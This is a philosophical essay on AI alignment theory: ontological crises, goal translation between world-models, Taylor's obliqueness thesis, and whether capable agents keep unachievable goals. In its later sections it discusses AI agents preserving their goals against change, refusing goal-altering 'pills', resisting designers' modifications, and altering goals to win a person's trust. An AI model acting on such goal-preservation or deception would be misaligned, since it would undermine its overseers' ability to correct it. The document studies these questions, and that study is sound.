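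Some final goals may depend on a supposition more directly. Suppose a man's only final goal is the happiness of a daughter he has never met, and he then learns that a swindler invented her. We can describe a world with souls, but it is unclear which possible worlds, if any, would contain that very daughter. A world in which he had some other daughter might not be enough, so his goal comes closer to being undefined than the goal about souls does.

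These two readings of Hume have different consequences for the orthogonality thesis. If discovering that a supposition is false removes only the derived goals and feelings such as hope that depend on it, greater knowledge will change what an agent does but not what it ultimately values, and the thesis has no new exceptions. If the discovery removes final goals too, an agent that knows there are no souls can't have the final goal of getting them into heaven. Greater intelligence would then tend to eliminate goals that rest on false suppositions, and a supporter of the thesis who relies on Hume would have to accept this.

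This concession would be limited. For Hume, beliefs alone don't motivate anyone, so discovering that there are no souls could remove a goal but couldn't supply a new one. The agent would then act on its other goals, or have nothing to pursue if it had none. The concession also wouldn't affect a goal such as making paperclips, which doesn't rest on a false supposition. Bostrom's own defence of the thesis doesn't depend on Hume either.

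## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

An agent that pursues paperclips has to work out what counts as a paperclip in each new model of the world it adopts, even though paperclips exist whatever physicists discover about matter. De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent uses an ontology, or model of its surroundings, to predict the results of its actions and to evaluate them. Designers who write a utility function by hand have to write it for an ontology they understand. If the agent later replaces that ontology, its goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent then has to resolve this before it can plan to achieve the goal.

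One of his examples is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function can be defined in terms of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them.

Designers could avoid the problem by making the agent care only about its own sensory input, which is the same kind of thing under every theory. De Blanc rejects this because designers want to change the world, and sensory input is only a proxy for that. For example, an agent that wanted its thermometer to show 20°C could put the thermometer in a warm box instead of heating the room.

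### De Blanc's method

De Blanc represents the old ontology, O₀, and the new one, O₁, as finite state models. Each has a limited number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At every step the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent observes something. Two kinds of table describe such a model:

- For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other.
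- A table A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

The possible actions and observations depend on the agent's body, so they are the same in both models. Only the hidden states and their tables differ.

The old utility function, U₀, assigns a number to each old state. To evaluate new states, the agent needs a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain. For example, it might match a new state with one old state with a probability of 0.7 and with another with a probability of 0.3. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

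U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state, given new state) × U₀(old state)

De Blanc wants the choice of φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should match the models perfectly if they have the same structure, and nearly perfectly if they have nearly the same structure.

To find such a map, he adds a second one, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can substitute for the other. The agent can predict what an action will do in the new model directly, or it can translate its present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. A good pair of maps makes these two predictions agree as closely as possible. The same should hold for predictions in the old model and for what each model implies about observations.

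He measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the approximate ones, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q).

This is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and infinite if q gives no chance to something that can happen. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make the following total as small as possible, where the sums include every action x:

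Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

In the expression φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, for example, the agent translates into the old model, predicts there, and translates back. (The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the two terms for observations, which don't fit the sizes of the tables. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth location has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

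His program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best one after ten runs was:

| New location | Matching old location | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

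The map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, is less clear-cut. It matches old location 2 with new location 2 with probability 0.715, new location 3 with probability 0.270, and new location 1 with probability 0.014. Suppose the agent is at new location 4 and moves left. In the new model, it arrives at location 3. In the roundabout prediction, new location 4 becomes old location 3, the agent moves to old location 2, and the translation back gives new location 3 a probability of only 0.270. The divergence is log(1/0.270), or about 1.3. If φ⁻¹ had always matched old location 2 with new location 2, new location 3 would have had a probability of zero and the divergence would have been infinite, so the program spreads the probability over several locations.

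De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds well for the old corridor, where the ends always come back as themselves and the middle locations do so about 85% of the time. It is less true of the new corridor, where the middle location comes back as itself with probability only 0.276 and usually comes back as one of its neighbours. Five locations can't be mapped onto four without some loss. The loss does no harm here, because the agent cares only about the right end.

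De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and searching for good maps is too slow when the models are large. It doesn't cover agents that get new sensors or limbs, models that divide time into steps of different lengths, or models in which quantities vary continuously. He hoped that studying how people reinterpret their own values would suggest a better method.

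### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

The concept of a happy person still made sense after neurons were discovered because it belongs to a higher level of description. In his comments to Tegmark, Yudkowsky expected designers to connect an AI's goals to physics through such higher levels.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, set a test problem for ways of making this connection. The task is to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures it by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But designers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of or how the agent's model represents it.

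The second difficulty is severe for AIXI-tl, the theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data. Its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict this data. One of those programs might contain a perfect simulation of every atom on Earth, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in it.

Arbital therefore considers a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. All its hypotheses describe universes of classical atoms, in which each atom has a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short program can count the diamonds in any such universe.

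Suppose the designers run this agent in our universe, and experiments reveal quantum effects. A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons surrounded by electrons, and go on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses include nuclei. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer.

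This agent chooses exactly as it would if it believed in quarks but didn't care what happened in any universe made of them. Like the agent that wanted a perpetual motion machine, it plans only for cases in which its choices make a difference to its goal, however improbable those cases are. Tegmark's AI might plan for hidden souls for the same reason. Unlike souls, though, diamonds exist, and this agent ignores them because its designers described them in the wrong terms.

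Arbital calls the task of reconnecting the goal "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. A theory of models with several levels would help. An engineer thinks about wings when she designs an aeroplane and about atoms when she does chemistry, and she knows in principle how the two are related, but no existing theory of probability describes this way of thinking. The problem would arise early, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics, and a utility function tied to the old representation would then fail.

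The entry suggests searching each new model for something that fits a description, such as clusters of parts bonded to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. Designers could also define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Or the agent could ask its programmers when unsure, although it would then face the same problem in finding the programmers in its new model.

A commenter on the entry thinks the toy example creates much of the difficulty. Because diamonds seem so simple, designers are tempted to describe the world by hand, which the commenter thinks would never work for a real AI. An agent that learned what "programmer" means from language and experience could relearn it the same way under a new theory of physics. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem, but finds the toy example a strange way to approach it.

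### Rescuing a goal

Learning in this way would help an agent recognise typical diamonds, but a new theory also brings unfamiliar cases. Once a diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the brain structures and abilities that people have. Someone who knew every fact about a chimpanzee's brain might still not know whether to count the chimpanzee as a person. So translating a goal into a new theory can also involve deciding what to value.

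A puzzle about automatic methods comes up in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*. Suppose a program could learn to translate our concepts from a limited set of factual questions and answers. If translation requires an understanding of our values, where did the program get that understanding? One participant suggests that it came from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find.

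Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a rule for such decisions: if something you value turns out to be made of certain parts, you should by default value those parts, arranged in that way, just as much. The entry imagines people who value warmth itself, not only the feeling of it. When scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, these people could despair that the universe contains no real warmth. Or they could conclude that particles in disordered motion are warmth, and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

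The entry presents this as advice, not as a prediction. It compares three kinds of agent:

- One is confused about whether moving particles have the value it used to see in warmth, and wants to settle the matter.
- One has stopped caring about warmth and doesn't want to care about it.
- One cares about the motion of particles as it used to care about warmth.

The last two are both consistent, so wanting to be consistent gives the confused agent no reason to become one rather than the other. Arbital appeals instead to the confused agent's intuition that it would be a pity to end up valuing nothing. Most people have this intuition, but an artificial agent may not. AIXI-atomic isn't confused, and no argument of this kind would persuade it.

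Some rescues require more thought. People who had valued both the heat of fires and the "heat" of chilli peppers would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Others might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that this fluid was what made warmth good. Arbital suggests that, after learning that caloric doesn't exist, they return to the liking for warmth they had before they heard of it and apply that to the new theory. Valuing whatever most resembles caloric instead, perhaps electricity, would not preserve that original liking.

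It makes a similar suggestion for someone who believes that goodness is whatever God commands and then loses her faith. She could despair, look for the nearest thing to a god, or return to the feelings about right and wrong that the theory was meant to explain. The last option seems the most appealing, but it only works for agents that have something earlier to return to. Programmers could give an AI the goal of maximising caloric without giving it any underlying liking for warmth, which would leave it with nothing to return to.

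### Values that depend on hidden variables

Human values raise the same problem even without a change in physics, because people and AI systems may model the world differently. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that what people value is a function of latent variables in their own models. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as a friend's happiness.

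*The pointers problem distilled* opens with an example in which an AI tries to find out what a person wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, out of view. He would much prefer a world without it, but he ranks the two worlds about equally because the pictures look the same. According to the paper, an AI that relied on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value, and would treat suffering as acceptable as long as nobody could see it.

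Telling the AI to optimise the real thing instead of the estimate doesn't help. The real thing is a variable in a human model, and the AI's model, even if much more accurate, may contain nothing that corresponds to it. If something does correspond, the designers still have to find it and make the AI care about it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* warns that people often confuse several related problems under the name "pointers problem".

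W. V. Quine's work made a general version of this difficulty familiar to philosophers: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for exceptions by considering two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different latent variables. They prove that, under certain simple conditions, one agent can be sure that its variables are functions of the other's. Without further assumptions, these are the most general conditions that guarantee a translation, and the result still holds if the variables satisfy them only approximately.

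If happiness met the conditions, an AI that made the same predictions as people would have the information needed to calculate it somewhere in its model. That would be a large step towards solving Wentworth's problem. But the result assumes that the two agents agree in their predictions, and an agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better. The agent in the corridor, for example, expected to reach the right end in three steps, but it took four. The theorems seem to fit best where an old theory still works within some limits, as Newton's theory of gravity does for slow objects and weak gravity. It is also unknown whether the variables people care about meet the conditions.

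### When several translations fit

In the 2014 discussion of Tegmark's essay, Wei Dai questioned the suggestion, made by both de Blanc and Yudkowsky, that people already know how to carry their values from one ontology to another. If they do, researchers only have to work out how they do it. Dai thought that people have no such ability, at least not in a general form that one could build into an AI. He considered carrying values over a hard philosophical problem, not a matter of reverse engineering.

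History gives some support to each side. People had no trouble keeping their idea of happiness when they learned that brains are made of neurons. But philosophers have argued for centuries about how free will and responsibility fit into a world of physical causes, and no answer has won general acceptance.

In the same discussion, the commenter who expected most goals to have several reasonable translations gave the examples of "myself" and "others", which people can describe in terms of particles in more than one way.

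The corridor gives a simple example of this. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four locations, which was both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor, the third from the left is location 3 and the second from the right is location 4. De Blanc's map gives location 3 a utility of 0.496 and location 4 a utility of 1, so the agent goes to location 4. That would be the wrong place if the agent's designers had wanted it to stand third from the left, perhaps because there was a door there. The original utility function doesn't specify which they meant. Even the goal of standing at the right end could have meant standing three steps from the left end, which is now location 4, though de Blanc finds this reading less plausible.

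An agent might try to treat the choice of translation like any other uncertainty. Suppose a diamond maximiser can make either 100 kilograms of carbon-12 diamonds, or 60 kilograms of carbon-12 diamonds and 60 of carbon-14 diamonds. If all carbon counts, the second plan is better by 20 kilograms. If only carbon-12 counts, the first is better by 40. If the agent gives a weight of w to the translation on which all carbon counts, the second plan has an average value of

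120 × w + 60 × (1 − w) = 60 + 60 × w,

which is more than 100 only if w is more than two thirds.

The agent's old goal doesn't determine w, and no experiment will, because the agent may already know everything about both kinds of carbon. Unlike a credence in rain, which evidence can support well or badly, w is part of the agent's values. Arbital recommends that an AI in this position ask its programmers instead of optimising a mixture of translations. That is a sensible precaution for designers, but an agent without programmers would have to choose some other way.

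The choice between translations often won't matter. A plan that makes twice as much of each kind of diamond as another is better under both. Many instrumental goals are also the same under both, since the agent needs energy, carbon and machinery whatever it decides about neutrons. It could gather these first and settle the question later. But the more powerful an agent is, the more often it will meet cases where the translations give different answers. An agent that was turning whole planets into diamond would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, which a jeweller hardly ever has to do.

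### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against the orthogonality thesis by pointing to the difficulty of translating goals into a new model of the world. She mainly disputes the strong form in Arbital, the claim that making an intelligent agent pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

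Her argument from ontological change is short:

1. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies.
2. The most natural way to express a utility function is in terms of an ontology.
3. Therefore, an agent's intelligence and its utility function are correlated.

She gives paperclips as one example. She thinks they matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and become less natural to care about as a mind's picture of the world differs more from ours. Some values may not fit into a realistic ontology at all.

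The argument from this correlation to a change in values depends on the claim that translations between models are inexact. If an agent used to describe heat as a quality of objects and now describes it as the motion of particles, its utility function is written differently. But if the translation is exact, the agent ranks every situation as it did before, just as a person who switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't start to prefer different weather.

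Taylor thinks they usually are. In an ideal case, the new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail. But the great changes in physics were different. Relativity contradicts Newton's theory, so fitting one to the other requires some distortion. A method could measure that distortion and keep it as small as possible, which is roughly what de Blanc does. Taylor asks why anyone should accept a particular measure, and suspects that the choice is a preference that rationality can't settle. This is a fair criticism of de Blanc's method, because he doesn't prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the right measure, and another measure might put the agent in a different part of the corridor.

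Dai replied that although nobody has found a good translation method, this is very weak evidence that none exists. He thinks there might be a general procedure for moving from any ontology to any other, and that finding it could solve many ethical problems at once. Taylor says a satisfactory solution would change her mind.

Another reply doesn't need a general method. A more intelligent agent usually keeps its old concepts when it learns new ones, because the old ones are still useful. Engineers who accept relativity still use Newton's equations to build bridges. An agent that wants to predict what happens in an office has to know what paperclips are, however much it knows about quantum fields. It could still recognise paperclips even if it found them an odd thing to value.

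Another of Taylor's arguments is that beliefs and values are not as separate as the orthogonality thesis suggests. The walker with the umbrella shows what she means. Imagine a second walker who doubles the weight of rain, which raises her credence from 0.6 to 0.75, but cares half as much about everything that happens when it rains:

| | Credence in rain | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it |
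|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 0.6 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Second walker | 0.75 | 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.125 | 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |

Each of the first walker's values is 1.6 times the second's, so they always make the same choice. An observer who sees only what they do can't tell which has the unusual beliefs and which has the unusual values. Taylor infers that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either. She considers this argument weaker than some of her others. It also seems to have a gap, because an observer may be unable to separate an agent's beliefs from its values even if its designers stored them in different files.

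Taylor doesn't claim that greater intelligence removes all freedom in what an agent can value. Even a perfect reasoner's beliefs and preferences depend partly on where it started. She guesses that values and intelligence are about three degrees from fully aligned, but admits she isn't sure what question this answers.

Some critics point out that an agent's world-model can be too simple for some goals. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* says that the orthogonality thesis must therefore be false, since a thermostat, for instance, can't want to preserve democracy. But Bostrom already makes an exception for simple minds and complicated goals, and this limit has no bearing on whether a brilliant mind could have a simple goal.

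### Selection and simple goals

In the 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace takes Taylor's argument further. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but denies that we should expect a self-improving agent to stay devoted to a simple goal it happened to acquire in training.

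According to the essay, an agent that wants paperclips has to keep the concept of a paperclip intact through every change in its picture of the world, and translate between that concept and whatever its physics describes. A rival that values intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake doesn't have this extra work, so it should win if the two compete for long enough. The essay therefore concludes, following the philosopher Nick Land, that agents end up valuing the convergent instrumental goals for their own sake.

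The argument works only if carrying a goal over puts an agent at a large enough disadvantage to matter, and the essay doesn't estimate the size of that disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser could spend a million years on science and expansion, behaving just like its rival, and think about paperclips only when it began to make them. The essay replies that an agent can pursue science as a means without having motives that would survive repeated changes in its model of the world and strong competition. Miller and colleagues reached a similar result about competition, but only by assuming that the slightest disadvantage was fatal. An agent that had already defeated all its rivals would be under much less pressure. According to the essay, even this agent would need ever more intelligence to keep control of what it had won, but that might give it only an instrumental reason to become more intelligent.

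In the discussion that followed, another critic argued that both forms of the orthogonality thesis are about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, not which minds competition would produce, so the thesis would still be true even if the essay were right about competition. Another commenter defended the essay by pointing out that it concedes only the weak form. A third doubted that selection favours intelligence at all, since ants have been enormously successful without much of it, and a world in which small programs could copy themselves using few resources might favour vast numbers of simple ones.

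The essay also suggests that a reflective agent would notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replies that people know their values are an accident of evolution and still care about them. If the reply is right, the essay's argument about costs and competition has to hold without this point.

The most direct challenge is that people easily keep their goals when their ontology changes. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art or lose interest in sex after a course on quantum mechanics, even though it overturns their picture of matter. Lumpenspace objected that a university course doesn't make students vastly more intelligent. The critic replied that the essay should then attribute changes in goals to the increase in intelligence, not to the change in ontology.

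Another participant said that whether a goal carries over depends on the discovery, since people who lose their belief in God often do change their goals. Many believers value their relationship with God for its own sake, and their new picture of the world doesn't include God. Students of quantum mechanics still believe that paintings and other people exist.

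## Whether capable agents keep or drop goals they cannot achieve

People often give up a goal once they are convinced that they can't achieve it. If highly intelligent agents always did the same, their lasting goals would all be achievable, even though they could have started with impossible ones. But goal-content integrity, the instrumental goal of keeping one's present final goals unchanged, seems to give agents a reason to keep even goals they can't achieve.

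### The reason to keep a goal

Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity is that an agent is more likely to work for its goals in the future if it still has them. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns of a better plan.

Arbital illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he expects taking it would lead to murders. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted before.

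Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy is destroyed, as long as another pursues the same goal. Omohundro expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

Let K be the probability that the goal comes about if the agent keeps it, and D the probability if the agent drops it. In terms of expected utility, keeping the goal is worth K − D. Suppose an agent wants a bridge across a river. The chance of a bridge is 0.7 if the agent keeps this goal and 0.1 if it loses interest, since someone else may still build one. Keeping the goal is then worth 0.6.

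If no policy can advance a goal, K and D are equal. Both are zero for a perpetual motion machine if the agent is certain that thermodynamics rules it out, and both are 0.5 for yesterday's coin toss. The agent therefore has no reason either to keep the goal or to drop it. Dropping it gives the same chance of success as any other policy, such as growing apples or building a laboratory.

An agent in this position wouldn't resist designers who wanted to change its goal, unless the way it breaks ties happened to make it resist.

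### When a goal costs more than it is worth

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. Some involve other agents, as when the paperclip maximiser rewrote its utility function to win Alice's trust. Omohundro mentions agents that add a taste for retribution to deter attackers, and criminal systems that accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. An agent can have reasons like these to change a goal whether or not the goal is achievable.

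Another of Bostrom's exceptions is more relevant to impossible goals. Storing and processing a utility function takes resources. If one part of it is expensive to keep and unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part. Let p be the probability that a situation arises in which this part makes a difference, g the average gain from having it in that situation, and c the cost of keeping it. The agent should delete it if

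c > p × g,

where the agent measures both the cost and the gain by its present utility function, including the part that it may delete.

For example, the agent that wanted both apples and a perpetual motion machine gave the machine a one in a million chance of being possible, and would give up at most 0.6 grams of apples to pursue it. If checking every decision for its effect on the machine reduced the harvest by even a gram over the agent's lifetime, the agent should stop caring about the machine. If it gave the machine a 50% chance instead, the goal would be worth up to 300 kilograms of apples, and the agent should keep it.

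The exception works only because the agent also wants apples. An agent that wanted only the machine would save some computing power by deleting its goal, but it would then have no tendency to use that power on the machine. If it was certain of failure, the saved power would be worthless to it, because savings have value only for a goal that the agent can still advance.

Omohundro thinks storage space will probably rarely matter. Most of the impossible goals discussed so far fit in a sentence, so a computer could store them in very little memory. Processing them might take more resources, but the agent could reduce that without deleting the goals, for example by checking only once a year for new findings in thermodynamics.

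### Which goals would last

These considerations suggest that if capable agents are more likely to drop unreachable goals than reachable ones, reachable goals will be over-represented among the goals that last. This is weaker than the claim that every capable agent has a reachable goal.

Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a minor final goal in addition to their main one, and that half of these minor goals are reachable. Each time the agents review their goals, they drop 1% of the remaining reachable ones and 3% of the remaining unreachable ones. After 50 reviews, about 303 reachable goals and 109 unreachable ones are left, so the reachable share has risen from a half to nearly three quarters. This is only a tendency, so someone who met one of these agents could not conclude that its minor goal was reachable just because the goal had lasted.

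The tendency depends on agents dropping unreachable goals more often, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would. One is that an agent whose only goal is impossible does equally well whether it keeps or drops that goal, so it has no reason to drop it and may keep it forever. Only agents with other goals gain by dropping the impossible one, and they gain very little if keeping it takes few resources.

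An agent also has a reason to keep a goal if it thinks there is even a small chance that the goal is achievable. Suppose an agent wants only the machine and gives it a one in a million chance of being possible. Its chance of success is 6 in ten million if it keeps the goal and practically zero if it drops it. The difference is tiny, but nothing else matters to this agent, so it will refuse a pill that would make it want apples instead, just as Gandhi refuses his. An agent with several goals might also keep an unreachable one if it placed an enormous value on success.

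Which goals an agent drops also depends on its beliefs. It may drop a goal that it wrongly thinks is impossible, or keep an impossible one because it hasn't found proof that the goal can't be achieved. More capable agents should make fewer of these mistakes, so the tendency to drop impossible goals might be stronger among them.

Some reachable goals also disappear because agents achieve them. Once an agent that wanted to find a certain proof has found it, that part of its utility function can't affect any further decision, so the agent may as well delete it. An agent looking for a proof that doesn't exist never has this reason to delete its goal. In the example of the 1,000 agents, if another 2% of the reachable goals disappeared at each review because agents had completed them, both groups would shrink at the same rate and the reachable share would stay at a half. The need to save storage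 favours goals that might still affect decisions, which aren't quite the same as reachable goals. Goals that an agent can always advance further, such as making more paperclips, should be the most likely to survive.

Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance, though it isn't his main hypothesis, that only some tractable goals are stable when a powerful AI with limited resources reflects on itself and changes. Arbital reports this with some caution about whether it quotes him correctly. The reason might be that an AI can adequately supervise its own retraining only if its goal is a direct function of its sensory data. An AI that wants a high reading on a sensor can check the reading after every change, but if it wants people to flourish, no single reading settles whether a new version of itself still serves that goal. This suggestion does not support the claim about reachable goals,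 though it could be mistaken for support.

The retraining might filter out an achievable goal, such as making people's lives better, yet keep an impossible one that is easy to check, such as getting a sensor to show 101 when its scale stops at 100. Arbital adds that Christiano's suggestion, if true, would be bad news, because the goals most worth giving to an AI might be among the unstable ones.

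In the discussion below the entry, Christiano also raises the possibility that a powerful agent contains many internal processes, some of which spread because they are good at spreading and not because they help with the agent's goal. If suppressing them takes constant effort, an agent that lets its character shift freely might have an advantage over one that keeps a fixed goal. This pressure would favour a tendency to expand, and it would work against achievable goals, such as making paperclips, as much as against impossible ones, such as building a perpetual motion machine.

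An example from a comment in the same discussion helps show how weak such pressures can be. Two projects compete to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by about a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive than its rival still has about a 48% chance of winning, though the disadvantage grows if the competition lasts long enough for luck to average out. Remembering one short impossible goal would presumably reduce an agent's productivity by far less than 5%, so competition would be slow to eliminate agents with such a goal.

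### The timing objection

The argument so far has assumed that an agent has a reason to keep a goal it can advance. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep such a goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to the goal while it still has the goal.

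One of their examples, as simplified by a critic in the online discussion of their paper, is about a woman called Marian who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will wake up on the second with no interest in the wall. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she doesn't paint. She worked on the goal while she had it. By the second day she no longer had it, so by not painting she wasn't neglecting the means to anything she wanted.

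The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that there won't be one unless she presses it. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will lack a means you need later. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails, it no longer has that goal.

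The critic answers that agents are irrational for not taking a necessary means to their goal, rather than for failing to achieve it. Other cases seem to support the critic. It would be irrational for Marian to throw all her paint into a river on the first day while she still wanted a blue wall, even if a neighbour later painted the wall for her. And someone who takes every sensible step but fails through bad luck has not been irrational.

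Much of the disagreement is about which goal an agent uses to judge its future. A commenter distinguishes two kinds of agent by what they add up over time:

- One kind adds up how good each future moment is according to the goal it has now. It will press the button, because a blue wall scores better by its present goal.
- The other kind adds up how good each moment is according to the goal it will have at that moment. It doesn't mind losing interest in the wall, and if it could, it would immediately give itself goals that were very easy to achieve.

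The second kind of agent would have a reason to replace an impossible goal. Almost any other goal would give it a better score, and the goal that at least one atom should exist would give it a perfect one. If capable agents were like this, most of the goals that last would be achievable. But the commenter finds such agents strange, and they don't fit the usual account of a final goal. An agent that swaps perpetual motion for the existence of an atom because the new goal is easier seems to have wanted success at any goal all along.

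Southan says that his argument doesn't assume either kind of agent. It requires only that abandoning a goal doesn't frustrate anything, and abandoning it need not satisfy anything. He also accepts that an agent can rationally keep a goal, because keeping it normally makes success more likely. The paper claims only that agents wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if they abandoned their goals, and doesn't predict that they will.

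That is compatible with a great deal of goal-content integrity in practice. As decision theorists usually describe it, an agent that maximises expected utility ranks every policy by its present utility function, including policies that would change what it wants later. Such an agent will keep its goal whenever K is greater than D and nothing outweighs the difference. The timing objection shows that this conclusion depends on the agent judging the future by its present goal. It may not be enough to require only that the agent take the means to whatever goal it has at the time.

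One participant in the discussion thinks people are likely to build AIs that judge the future in this way, because people roughly do so themselves and present AIs seem to as well, to some extent. Southan finds this plausible but points out that the argument covers only the agents people are likely to build, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligence, however alien.

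The two sides have less to disagree about if the goal is impossible. Suppose Marian wants the wall to be blue all over and red all over at the same time, and she knows this can't happen. Pressing the button is no longer a means to what she wants, because no action could bring it about. The critic therefore has no grounds for calling her irrational if she drops the goal, and Southan and his co-authors never considered that irrational.

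### People and their genes

Besides goals that lose their meaning, Tegmark has another reason to doubt goal-content integrity: people become much more intelligent as they grow up, and often don't keep their childhood goals. He sees no evidence that such goal changes stop above some level of intelligence. He thinks there may even be hints that more intelligent people are more inclined to change their goals in response to new insights.

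Tegmark compares a programmed goal with the "goal" of our genes. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes by giving them rough rules that worked well enough in their ancestors' environment. People want sex, for example, but if they wanted as many descendants as possible, men would be eager to donate sperm. People like sweet food because liking it once helped their ancestors avoid starvation, and now they drink diet soda. They use contraceptives without guilt because they are loyal to their feelings rather than to the genetic goal behind them. Tegmark suggests that an AI that came to understand itself might find its programmed goal as banal as people find the goal of their genes, and look for loopholes in it.

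Yudkowsky answered this in his comments on the essay. Passing on genes was never a goal that human brains represented and pursued, so people who use contraceptives aren't rejecting a final goal of their own. Evolution doesn't plan or foresee, and the "purpose" we attribute to it is different in kind from a purpose in someone's mind. The argument for goal-content integrity is about the goals an agent actually has, so it doesn't imply that an agent will respect the intentions of whatever made it.

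He also denied that every agent must let rough rules override its real goal. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, assigned a default value to keeping its queen, as a guide to winning, but it would sacrifice the queen if it calculated that doing so led to checkmate.

This reply is convincing as a defence of goal-content integrity. It is less reassuring for designers, who are in evolution's position if their methods produce an AI that pursues rough substitutes for what they intended. Yudkowsky also didn't expect every young AI to preserve its values. He thought an AI might start out as a mixture of self-modifying rules. Once some part of it learned to reason about the consequences of changing its own code, that part could take over, and the AI's goals would settle when it could predict precisely what each change to itself would do. Many goals might disappear before that point for reasons unrelated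 to whether they were achievable.

On childhood goals, Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Some changes that look like a new final goal may also serve an older one. For example, a person who doesn't yet care about children may decide to have one because she wants to be the kind of person who loves someone for that person's own sake.

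The comparison with genes also doesn't support the idea that agents drop goals because they can't achieve them. If people have "dropped" the goal of having more descendants, they did so even though it is achievable. A man who wanted thousands of descendants could probably find a way to have them.

### Reflecting on final goals

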